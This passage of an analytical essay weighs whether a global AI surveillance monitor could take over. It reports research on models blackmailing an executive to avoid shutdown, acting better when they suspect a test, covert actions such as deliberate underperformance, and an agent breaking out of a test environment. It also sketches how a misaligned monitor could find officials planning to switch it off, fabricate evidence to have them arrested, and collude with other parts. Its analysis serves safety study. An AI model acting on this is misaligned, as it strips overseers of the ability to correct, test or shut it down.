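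A monitor would benefit most from the speed of these systems. The same forecaster says that AI can do in half an hour the research that takes him a week. Hindustan Times reports that a prediction from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000, while one AI company charges a few dollars for one and produces it in ten minutes. At $3 each, one forecast for every person in the world would cost $24 billion.

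None of these contests involved predicting which private individuals would commit a crime, and a good Brier score would mean little if they had. If 8,000 of the world's eight billion people were plotters, a forecaster who gave everyone a zero chance of being one would miss all of them and still get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.000001.

A monitor also has to predict how people will react to its actions, for example whether a suspect will release a virus early if police knock on the door. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test about a year ago found that AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, will that happen?" Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI is still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters. A system attempting a takeover would need the same skill to judge whether a general would obey a forged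 order, or how a government would respond to a power cut.

### Finding out about plans to switch it off

Turchin lists simulations that predict people's behaviour among the tools that could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition. He also says that a system built to gain power through superior information could be turned directly into AI Police. It should also be possible to turn a monitoring system into one that gains power, and its own overseers would be obvious people for it to predict first.

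Secret coordination often looks much the same whatever its purpose. In *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere* (2013), the sociologist Kieran Healy took the membership lists of seven clubs and political groups in Boston from before the American Revolution, which named 254 men. He put them into a matrix A, with a row for each man, a column for each group, and a 1 for each membership. The product AAᵀ gives the number of groups each pair of men had in common. Healy used these links to calculate who connected the others, and Paul Revere, one of the organisers of the revolt, ranked highest. The calculation used no letters or speeches, and it would have worked equally well whether or not the revolt was just.

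A monitor that can find terrorist cells this way can also find a group of officials who plan to correct it or switch it off. A shielded room would hide their words, but the monitor might still detect who had left a phone outside and who had started meeting people they previously ignored. If it could predict the plan before the officials had agreed on it, it would have more time to stop them.

Searching only the officials who are able to switch off the monitor avoids the low base rate that makes a global search so difficult. Suppose there are 200 such officials and ten of them are secretly planning to do it. With 99 per cent sensitivity and 99.9 per cent specificity, the monitor would on average flag 9.9 of the ten and only 0.19 of the others, so about 98 per cent of its flags would be right. Even with 90 per cent for both, it would flag nine planners and 19 others, and it could easily watch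 all 28 closely.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested what models might do with such knowledge. They gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several other companies' models did so in about 80 per cent or more. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. The models also didn't have to predict the plan, because it was in the emails. Real officials might hide such a plan better, but a global monitor would know much more about them.

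If the monitor were set to shut down automatically, the overseers could inspect it without first making a plan that it might detect. For example, a mechanical device might switch it off on random days, or it might stop unless several people renewed its permission every week. But a misaligned monitor could still predict which of these people was likely to refuse renewal and put pressure on that person. The world would also have no protection from plotters while the monitor was off.

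Turchin worries that centralised systems often have a blind spot at their own centre, and suggests that a network without a centre might avoid it. But people trying to correct a misaligned monitor would need such a blind spot.

### Recognising a test

Overseers would want to test the monitor by staging false plots and seeing how it responded. But its work would include telling real plots apart from film shoots, novelists' research and undercover police operations. A system that can do this may well recognise a staged plot too, especially since it would probably be monitoring the people who staged it. A misaligned system could then behave well only when it was being tested.

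Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of conversations and of agents at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models which were which. Its main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and for each of the three companies, the newest model in the study scored higher than that company's older ones.

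The researchers asked the models directly whether a conversation was a test, so the scores may overstate how often models would notice one on their own. The scores would be too low if the models hid their ability to recognize tests, which nobody has ruled out. Another complication is that Claude's conversations looked more like real use to every model than those from other companies' models, apparently because of how Claude writes.

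A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. In each, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. They then gave the models 1,000 questions from an honesty test and had another model judge whether the answers showed any awareness of being tested. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed none, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers showed some. The pattern may partly reflect differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary messages. Still, overseers who read only what a monitor wrote could easily miss that it had recognised a test.

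This matters only if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert actions, such as lying about their work or deliberately doing badly. In one simulated task, a model took a chemistry test after finding a document stating that models that scored too high would not be released. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent on 26 sets of tests unlike those it was trained on.

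The trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. This is good evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour, so the training may have worked less well than the headline figures suggest. However, the tasks were artificial, and most of the covert actions were minor.

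Lynch and colleagues found a larger difference in a version of their blackmail experiment in which they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else may explain the difference. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one advanced model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

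Overseers could test the monitor without staging anything by replaying recordings of real plots and real innocent behaviour whose outcomes they already know. They would have to use an isolated copy of the monitor, because one with live access could compare the recordings with current news. Even an isolated copy might treat the loss of live access as evidence of a test.

Another approach is to interfere with the monitor's internal awareness that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or removed internal patterns linked to this awareness and changed how safely the models behaved. Doing this to a monitor might make it worse at telling an undercover police officer from a real terrorist, if the same patterns help with that, but nobody has tested whether they do.

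## What a takeover needs beyond watching

Suppose a misaligned monitor passed every test its overseers set. It would know where officials lived, what they were planning and how to get into their computers, but it would not yet control anything. To take over, it would have to turn this knowledge into control that people could not reverse.

### What the lists of requirements include

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the use of each:

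- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent;
- strategising, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition;
- social manipulation, to escape human control and win support;
- hacking, to escape control and to steal hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, to create military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, to earn money for the takeover.

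An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The AI would not need all six superpowers at the start, because an AI that was very good at AI research might be able to give itself the others. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then carries out its plan openly. Bostrom's list includes surveillance only as something the AI could invent, whereas a global monitor would have it from the beginning.

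Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks an AI could defeat humanity without any superhuman abilities. By defeat he means that it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that a system about as capable as a person takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. There are about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so with the computing power they had used for training, its developers could run

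10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million copies

for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If each copy took 100 times as much computing power to run, there would be only 3 million.

People who noticed a revolt could switch off the data centres. The AI copies would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build factories without anyone shutting them down. They might get human allies to rent one through blackmail, deception or an honest promise of good treatment later. Or they might stay on a company's servers and fake the records to seem to be working for the company. From either place, they could develop weapons, build robots, or get into enough computers to disable everyone else's equipment.

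Karnofsky suggests that people who doubt an AI without a body could be dangerous imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet attacking Earth through the internet. We should certainly worry about these attackers, but they, like the AI, would need someone on Earth to rent buildings and plug in servers.

The table compares these requirements with the four monitoring capabilities. It adds two requirements that neither list states explicitly: recognised authority, and the means to maintain the supply of power and chips without human workers.

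| What a takeover may need | From the four capabilities | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Supplied | Intrusion is one of the four |
| Warning of opposition | Supplied | Live access and prediction of intent show who may resist |
| Human allies | Partly supplied | Person models find people to recruit or blackmail, but persuasive skill comes from elsewhere |
| Strategy | Partly supplied | Predicting reactions helps to choose between plans, but somebody has to think of the plans |
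| Money | Partly supplied | Intrusion makes theft possible, but not steady earnings |
| Computers safe from shutdown | Partly supplied | A monitor can hide in other people's systems, but large models need specialised servers |
| Better AI and new weapons | Missing | A monitor could steal designs, but would still have to develop and make the weapons |
| Physical force | Missing | Knowing where a general is does not stop him |
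| Factories | Missing | Factory records do not produce anything |
| Recognised authority | Missing | Soldiers and officials do not obey whoever knows most about them |
| Power and chips without human workers | Missing | Machines would have to do the mining, building and repairs |

The overlap between monitoring and takeover is large. The four capabilities make most routes to a takeover easier, and they particularly help an AI stay hidden until the end. But they aren't sufficient, because a system with all four might have nothing to fight with. They also aren't necessary, since 300 million copies of a skilled researcher might develop a decisive weapon in a hidden laboratory while knowing very little about most of the world's population.

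The last row of the table matters most after a takeover has apparently succeeded. If 10 per cent of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would lose half of them in under seven years. Replacing them would be very hard without people. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has around 100,000 parts. The AI could force people to keep working, as human conquerors have done. But as long as it needed them, they could strike or sabotage the power supply, so its control could still be reversed.

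### What an enforcement arm adds

Nearly every proposal for a global monitor would give it some of what a takeover needs beyond watching, because finding a plotter is useless unless something stops the plotter. The monitor's enforcement arm is the police, drones, robots or software powers that act on its findings.

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, human officers decide how to respond to an alarm. A misaligned monitor could send these officers false reports, even though it could not give them orders. Suppose ten officials secretly plan to switch it off. The monitor reports that they are about to release a pathogen, and fabricates convincing messages and purchase records. The officers believe they have only hours to act, so they arrest all ten and investigate later.

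If states were already jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, jailing ten officials by mistake might not look unusual. Colleagues who knew the officials personally might protest, but so might the colleagues of everyone else in prison.

The scale of the work would also push the monitor's builders to use machines. A single round of the test in the previous section would flag about eight million innocent people. If the monitor gave only a day's warning and each visit took two officers a full day, visiting them all would take 16 million officers. Drones and robots would be much cheaper, and each officer they replaced would be one fewer person who might notice something wrong.

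Goertzel's Nanny would not have to deceive any officers, because it would control its robots directly. It would also have links to the factories that make them. Its builders would tell it to help end scarcity of food, water, housing and computers. Goertzel doesn't explain how it would do this, but making computers plentiful would presumably give it a large role in the chip industry, and it might eventually no longer need human workers.

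The Nanny would also have authority. Critics told Goertzel that his plan would require a world government, and he replied that it "sort of" would. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. In both cases, people would be used to obeying the Nanny. So before it did anything wrong, it would already have most of what the table lists as missing, whereas the monitor in Bostrom's scheme would have to obtain those things by fraud.

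A monitor could also enforce its decisions through software alone, by freezing accounts, locking doors and cutting off phones. This could greatly disorganise opponents, but it would not stop an engineer from physically cutting a data centre's power cable.

### Winning power through information

Turchin describes a route on which surveillance wins power first and becomes a police force afterwards. It begins in the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, which he thinks would have the money, data and secrecy to build the best narrow AI. The service aims at what he calls informational dominance, in which its enemies can keep no secrets from it. The plan has four steps:

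1. The superpower gains a decisive advantage and can be sure that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It creates the AI Police, which control every possible source of global risk.
4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets such research proceed slowly along a safe path.

Information would help with the takeover because it might reveal where all the enemy's nuclear weapons were and which codes would disable them. A superpower that convincingly showed it had this information might force its rivals to accept inspections without a war. It could also use information to find out whether it was ahead of them. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which left the United States unsure how close the Soviets were to having one. By contrast, Turchin argues, the Allied codebreakers of the Second World War could tell that they were ahead,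 because Germany would have switched to harder codes if it had been able to break codes as well as they could.

The codebreakers helped the Allies by reading a great many German military messages for years, but the Allies still needed armies to win. The superpower in Turchin's plan also has nuclear weapons, soldiers and factories before it builds any AI. So the plan supports the claim that information can make existing force far more effective, but not that it can replace force.

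Turchin thinks even a superpower's decisive advantage might last no more than a year, and he warns that overestimating it could start a world war. He also says that not every system that won power could become AI Police, because one that only works out how to win a nuclear war would be useless for policing. A monitoring system that tried to move from policing to conquest would have the data but would still have to find an army.

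### Agencies that watch on a vast scale

The strongest historical objection is that secret services have watched people on a vast scale without ruling the world. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees at its height and around 189,000 informants near the end, in a country of about 16 million people. That is one employee for every 180 inhabitants and one informant for every 87. At the same density, a worldwide Stasi would have about 44 million employees and 92 million informants.

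The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects communications from much of the world. It has around 40,000 staff and a budget of about 10 billion dollars, according to estimates from the 2010s that Turchin cites. That budget is about 1 per cent of what Bostrom's neck tags would cost each year. China's central and local governments spent about 1.24 trillion yuan, or nearly 200 billion dollars, on domestic security in 2017. China has around 2 million police officers, and more than half of the billion surveillance cameras forecast for the end of 2021 were expected to be there.

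None of these organisations controls the world, and the Stasi could not even save the government it worked for. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reform. The Stasi knew the march was coming, and thousands of police and soldiers stood ready but let the marchers pass. A month later a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse border crossing in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge that night, could not get clear instructions from his superiors and opened the gate himself. The Stasi ceased to exist in January 1990.

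This is good evidence that surveillance alone does not bring control. It is weaker evidence about an AI monitor with an enforcement arm, because the agencies had limits that such a monitor might not have. Their staff could read or listen to only a small part of what they collected. The agencies also worked for governments that had their own aims and could cut their budgets, and an NSA analyst who might read a general's messages could not order him to attack.

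Above all, these agencies consisted of people, who can change their minds. Jäger had served loyally for 25 years when he decided that keeping the gate shut was too dangerous. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many of the agency's secret documents. The objection therefore depends on the assumption that a monitor would also rely on people like these.

### Replacing people who can refuse

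In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine what might happen if that assumption failed. They focus mainly on a president, general or company executive who uses AI to seize a country. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line obeyed, but by then the refusals had caused an uproar, and Nixon left office the following August.

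Refusal is an even better check on secret plans, since one person can expose them. Suppose a plan needs k people and each independently has a chance q of revealing it. Then

chance that it stays secret = (1 − q)ᵏ

If each person has a 5 per cent chance of talking, a plan that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. These figures assume that each person decides independently whether to talk. Real conspirators don't, because they watch and encourage one another, but the chance of secrecy still falls quickly as a plan involves more people.

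According to Davidson and colleagues, AI could remove this check in three ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which each generation of AI would then pass on to the next one it helped design. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack into the army's robots.

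The replacements would need to be numerous, and Davidson and colleagues think they could be. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, a range that includes Karnofsky's 300 million. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below 1 dollar. But no robot can yet do everything a soldier or an electrician does, and Davidson and colleagues say the risks they describe depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of early 2025.

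An AI might not have to replace a whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A global monitor would be unusually good at that, because it would know which commanders were likely to intervene and might be able to cut off their communications. But taking one capital is much easier than controlling every country with nuclear weapons. The monitor could try to act in all of them at once, but that would give it more chances to fail.

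A coup by a person using AI could lead to a takeover by a misaligned AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if the AI were secretly misaligned, the coup might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make the AI's takeover very easy, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. But the commenter adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotter, that would be a sign that alignment was working.

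Governments might also gradually replace people who can refuse orders with AI, without anyone planning a coup. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that if criminals used AI-guided drones to kill people, the police might need AI surveillance and drones of their own, just as they need cars because criminals have them. If one company's AI were far ahead of the others, only that AI could protect people from it, so the police and army would depend on that company. The post proposes laws requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking that they comply.

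Training AI soldiers to refuse illegal orders might also preserve some of the check. This would help against an ambitious president, but much less against a misaligned monitor that ran the robots itself or had hacked into them. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems may know less than people about their situation and so be easier to fool. A monitor would be well placed to fool them. The researchers also expect war, pandemics and natural disasters to weaken scrutiny. A global monitor is most likely to win support after a disaster, when its enforcement arm would get the least scrutiny.

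### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people can alter the Earth's climate and prehistoric people, whose brains were much the same, could not, mostly because they lacked the tools and accumulated knowledge. An AI could therefore be extremely capable and still have little power, as long as people were careful about what they let it control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand reliable work on unimportant tasks before handing over important ones, and they think systems that badly misread their instructions would fail at this stage.

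The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a related doubt about Bostrom's book. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent computer might be to a person what a person is to a mouse, but Davis asks what would happen if it were more like what an elephant is to a mouse.

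An AI would not have to accumulate knowledge as slowly as humans did, because it learns from what people have already written. It also does not have to wait for people to give it access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into a production database that nobody had meant to open to them. A system can also deceive people by doing well on early, unimportant tasks that it recognises as tests, until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem but do not think it makes their approach unworkable.

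Caution also varies widely between organisations. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update and posted abuse for hours before the company took it offline. It soon returned, and people kept using it. A chatbot is very different from a drone force, and hospitals and armies are usually more careful than social networks. But one careless government might be enough to allow a takeover if it ran an important part of a global monitor.

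Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still seems right to me, and it strengthens the case against a global monitor. The safeguard they rely on is people's slowness to give AI power, but the builders of a monitor would set out to give it power over everyone, perhaps in a hurry. So someone could accept all of *AI as Normal Technology* and be more afraid of a mediocre AI in charge of the world's police than of a brilliant one that only answered questions.

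### Whether a monitor would want to take over

A monitor with every capability and a large army of robots would still not take over unless doing so served its aims. Karnofsky deliberately sets aside whether it would. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems try to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and argues that anything able to succeed should worry us before we know its aims. This caution about a new machine is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the machine would try to take over.

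The best-known argument that an AI would have reasons to take over is Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, by breaking into other people's machines if necessary, because they would help it play better. Almost any other goal would give it similar reasons. The robot only needs to be able to work out what would help it win; it doesn't have to hate people or love power.

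Goertzel calls Omohundro's paper "an instant classic" but thinks it does not apply to his Nanny. In his view, its arguments are mainly evolutionary and concern an AI that competes for survival with others of roughly equal intelligence and power. The Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody secretly built one or it met aliens. It would be cleverer and more powerful than any human, and part of its job would be to keep things that way for 200 years.

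This reply misses much of Omohundro's argument. The chess robot has no rivals to out-compete for survival, and its reasons come from calculating how to reach its goal. Goertzel's Nanny would calculate in the same way, because he wants it to choose the actions that best achieve its goals. He is probably right that a system that already controlled the world would have little need to seize more power. But it would have a reason to keep the power it had, even from overseers who had found a mistake in its goals and wanted to correct it.

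The evidence from real systems is limited. The agents at Hugging Face sought access they had not been given, much as Omohundro's chess robot would, but only to complete a short task. Many of today's models also lack the fixed, explicit goals that Omohundro and Goertzel have in mind, and may behave less consistently than the robot, for better or worse.

Goertzel would have the Nanny prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. A new device for switching it off would be such a technology, so this instruction would give the Nanny a motive to resist even if its builders had written down exactly what they meant. Its inhibition against unpopular actions and its duty to stay open to correction might restrain it, but Goertzel doesn't say which instruction should take priority when they conflict.

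## Whether a weaker or divided system could do the monitoring

The builders of a global monitor could try to make it too weak to take over, for example by not giving it robots, factories or authority over the whole world. They could also divide the work among several systems so that none of them could take over alone.

### Yudkowsky's case against weak systems

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" for a single large action, done with AI, that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would need to be to carry out a pivotal act. Setting up a monitor that stopped every dangerous AI project would also be a pivotal act, and it would last longer than burning the GPUs, which manufacturers could replace.

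In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. By safe he means that the AI could not do great harm even if it were misaligned, just as a sponge could not. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Other developers will be able to build a dangerous AI soon after the first one can, so somebody has to stop them all.
2. People cannot do this by themselves, because those developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who might try to make them.
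3. An AI would therefore have to find a way that people could not have found.
4. People could not check such a plan well enough to know it was safe, and an AI able to devise it could also do enormous damage.

The step from ingenuity to danger is the weakest part of this argument. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, and nobody expects it to take over. AlphaFold doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, as Yudkowsky would point out, but that doesn't show that no safe program could. He asserts that "nothing like that exists" and that there is no reason why it should. His evidence is that people he knows have looked for a weak pivotal act without finding one. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes pivotal acts, quotes this passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and agrees with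 it. A failed search by a fairly small group is modest evidence, though it is reasonable to ask anyone who proposes a weak monitor exactly what it would do.

Supporters of a weak monitor could also reply that it needs AI to handle the amount of work, not to be ingenious. A competent detective can read one man's messages and notice that he is buying incubators, but no police force can do this for eight billion people. Perhaps a monitor could succeed using only ideas that a detective could have had. This is a good reply to the claim that people could not understand the monitor's plans, but it doesn't make the monitor safe, because AIs could be dangerous through numbers alone. Karnofsky thinks 300 million AI copies could defeat humanity even if none were cleverer than a person.

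Yudkowsky also argues that an AI's skill at tasks we want it to do carries over to tasks we don't. His example is that nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones. The example is persuasive because colour makes no difference to driving. A program that drives cars still can't fly a helicopter, so how far a skill carries over depends on how much the two tasks have in common. For a monitor, the wanted and unwanted tasks often have a great deal in common. Finding a terrorist cell is very like finding a group of officials who plan to switch the monitor off, and a monitor that can break into a secret laboratory's computers could also break into a hospital's if both run the same software. Monitoring has less in common with building a robot factory, so less of the skill would carry over.

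### How hard a safe Nanny would be to build

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon, who worked at the institute later renamed MIRI, objected that the AI Nanny's programmers would have to solve most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, meaning a vastly superhuman AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for people. The problems overlap because a Nanny told to prevent dangerous technologies has to tell a vaccine from a weapon, decide how much force is acceptable, and understand an instruction as its programmers meant it.

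Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be significantly easier to build than a Friendly AI, and he found the claim that it would be harder "wholly implausible". A Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself, and people cannot fully foresee what something much more intelligent than them will do. The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing itself quickly, so its builders could leave those problems for later. Turchin cites a similar argument by Alex Mennen, that an AI's goals would be easier to keep track of if it did not improve itself.

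Both sides could be right. If a Friendly AI requires solving ten problems and a Nanny requires solving eight of them, the Nanny is easier to build, as Goertzel says, but it gives researchers extra time only for the other two. Neither side has produced a list that shows how many problems the two systems share.

Goertzel's optimism also depended on the kind of AI he expected. In 2011 he thought that advanced AI would probably have explicitly written goals, like his own project OpenCog, and that turning it into a Nanny would not be too hard. He accepted that the problem might be more serious for an AI copied from the human brain, if its designers poorly understood how it worked. LLMs are not copies of brains, but their developers also understand their inner workings poorly, and train them instead of writing out their goals. By Goertzel's own reasoning, a Nanny built from an LLM would be harder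 to make safe than the one he had in mind. LLMs are much better than older software at working out what people mean by ordinary instructions, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but a system that understands what its overseers want can still do something else.

### Data in place of general intelligence

Turchin starts from a contradiction. The world needs a powerful AI to police dangerous AI, but a powerful AI is exactly what the policing is meant to prevent. He proposes an AI that gets its strength from data and resources while its intelligence stays narrow. The machines that helped break the German Enigma code in the Second World War were like this. They tested possible settings far faster than people could, but they could not reason about the war.

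Turchin lists many narrow systems that might contribute, including programs that search criminal records for patterns, controllers for drone swarms, code-breaking computers and programs that win strategy games. He thinks a government would have to combine several of them to gain a real advantage. Combining them is difficult because a program that plays strategy games needs a model of the world to play in. Turchin suggests that people could write the model by hand, or that another system could turn any real-world situation into a game. Such a system would need the general intelligence he hopes to avoid, and he considers a perfect model of the world unlikely without general AI.

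Progress since Turchin wrote has mostly counted against his approach. In the tests described earlier, general-purpose LLMs put names to anonymous accounts, wrote phishing emails, broke into simulated company networks and forecast public events about as well as skilled people. Nobody had to invent a separate kind of AI for each task. The test closest to Turchin's approach used life2vec, a model trained on Danish government records, which did only somewhat better than rival methods. These tasks are too different for the comparison to show that data can't substitute for general intelligence. But a government that wanted a monitoring system soon would almost certainly start with a general model.

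Developers could restrict the model to one job by training it further on a single task, blocking other requests, or leaving some subjects out of its training data. Leaving subjects out limits the model's capabilities, but a system that looks for people growing pathogens has to know how people grow them. Blocking requests limits only what people can use the model for. AISI could switch off the cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and find that the model was very capable at hacking, so a monitor that looked narrow in use could still have many other skills.

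### Separate services and tools

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objects to the assumption that very advanced AI must be a single agent with aims of its own. He describes a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating, designing parts or writing software, including software for new services. Together they could do everything a general intelligence could. His favourite example is translation. A translation service could be superhumanly good and draw on enormous knowledge of the world, but its job would still end when it returned the text.

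A monitor could consist of such services. One program would transcribe speech, another would recognise laboratory equipment in pictures, and another would compare purchases. None would need a goal that lasted beyond its current task, so none would have the reasons that Omohundro's chess robot has for staying switched on. Drexler warns that services could still help people build dangerous agents or carry out harmful projects, and he doesn't claim that using them solves the control problem. In 2023, looking back on his report, he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than a set of services. But he said LLMs had surprised him, because he had expected a specialised system for each service and a single general technology now provided many of them. He also thought that people would probably build general agents anyway.

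Karnofsky made a related proposal in 2011, which he called "tool AI". Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An advanced AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some purpose, then explaining the calculation to a person instead of acting on it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will turn their tools into agents. Part of his case is about speed. If a person accounts for a share h of the time that a process takes, then even infinitely fast software can speed it up by a factor of at most

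1 / h.

Suppose that software takes five minutes to prepare a case and an officer takes 15 minutes to check it. Software that worked instantly would make the process only a third faster, while removing the officer would make it four times as fast. Gwern gives the American drone programme as an example of the resulting pressure to remove human checks. The Air Force has struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he sees signs that the pilots it has are starting to approve decisions without scrutiny.

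Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to look at. A monitor that can turn a camera or question a suspect will learn more than one that has to wait for data. He adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can refrain from acting when acting would not help, provided it has enough experience to tell when that is. The proof covers performance, not safety, so a cautious government might knowingly accept a tool that performs worse. A world with only one monitor would also face less of the ordinary competitive pressure to use an agent. But the monitor's targets would compete with it, and a rogue AI that could copy itself in minutes would leave officers little time to read a tool's explanations.

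LLMs learned most of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, which weakens the claim that tools must be less intelligent. But it doesn't show that such models will stay tools. GPT-3 was trained this way, and Gwern was struck by how well it could play the part of an agent when asked.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose a government asks a tool for the best plan to find secret laboratories with the government's existing resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anyone else available, so the best plan may well be to connect it to the drones and let it run the search. The tool could give this advice without wanting power, and the advice might even be correct.

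*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are already making their models act more independently because customers want this. It also recalls that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test. The incident was minor, but the testers had not planned for the model to do this.

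### Splitting the monitor into parts

A government could divide the monitoring among several parts so that none had everything it needed for a takeover, even if each part were a capable agent. The simplest way is to give data collection, analysis and action to separate parts.

| Part | What it controls | What it lacks | How it could mislead the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Software on phones, and ways into computers | Power to choose or arrest suspects | Forge data or leave some out |
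| Analysis | Person models and the list of suspects | Access to devices, and physical force | Accuse innocent people or clear guilty ones |
| Enforcement | Police, drones and robots | The data behind each accusation | Report arrests or searches that never happened |

This division would help. A misaligned analysis system could not install software on a general's phone, and it could send a drone after him only if the enforcement part accepted its report. But each part relies on information from the others, as the last column shows, so division protects people only if the parts do not collude and people can judge what each part produces.

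Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to make deals with one another that leave people out. Suppose one AI designs a machine and another checks the design for danger. The designer could hide something in the machine that would later reward the checker for approving it, and people might not understand the design well enough to notice. Drexler thinks collusion is easy to disrupt. He would give the systems different knowledge and roles, have some compete to find faults in the others' proposals, and give critics no memory of earlier cases, so that they could not build a relationship.

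Yudkowsky's strongest version of the argument concerns AIs that can reason reliably about each other's code, which nobody has shown that current systems can do. But AIs may not need this ability to collude. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. This suggests that designers can easily overlook a channel between systems, though it did not test Drexler's scheme, because none of the agents was a critic. Drexler's rule about memory would also be awkward for a monitor, which may have to follow one suspect for months.

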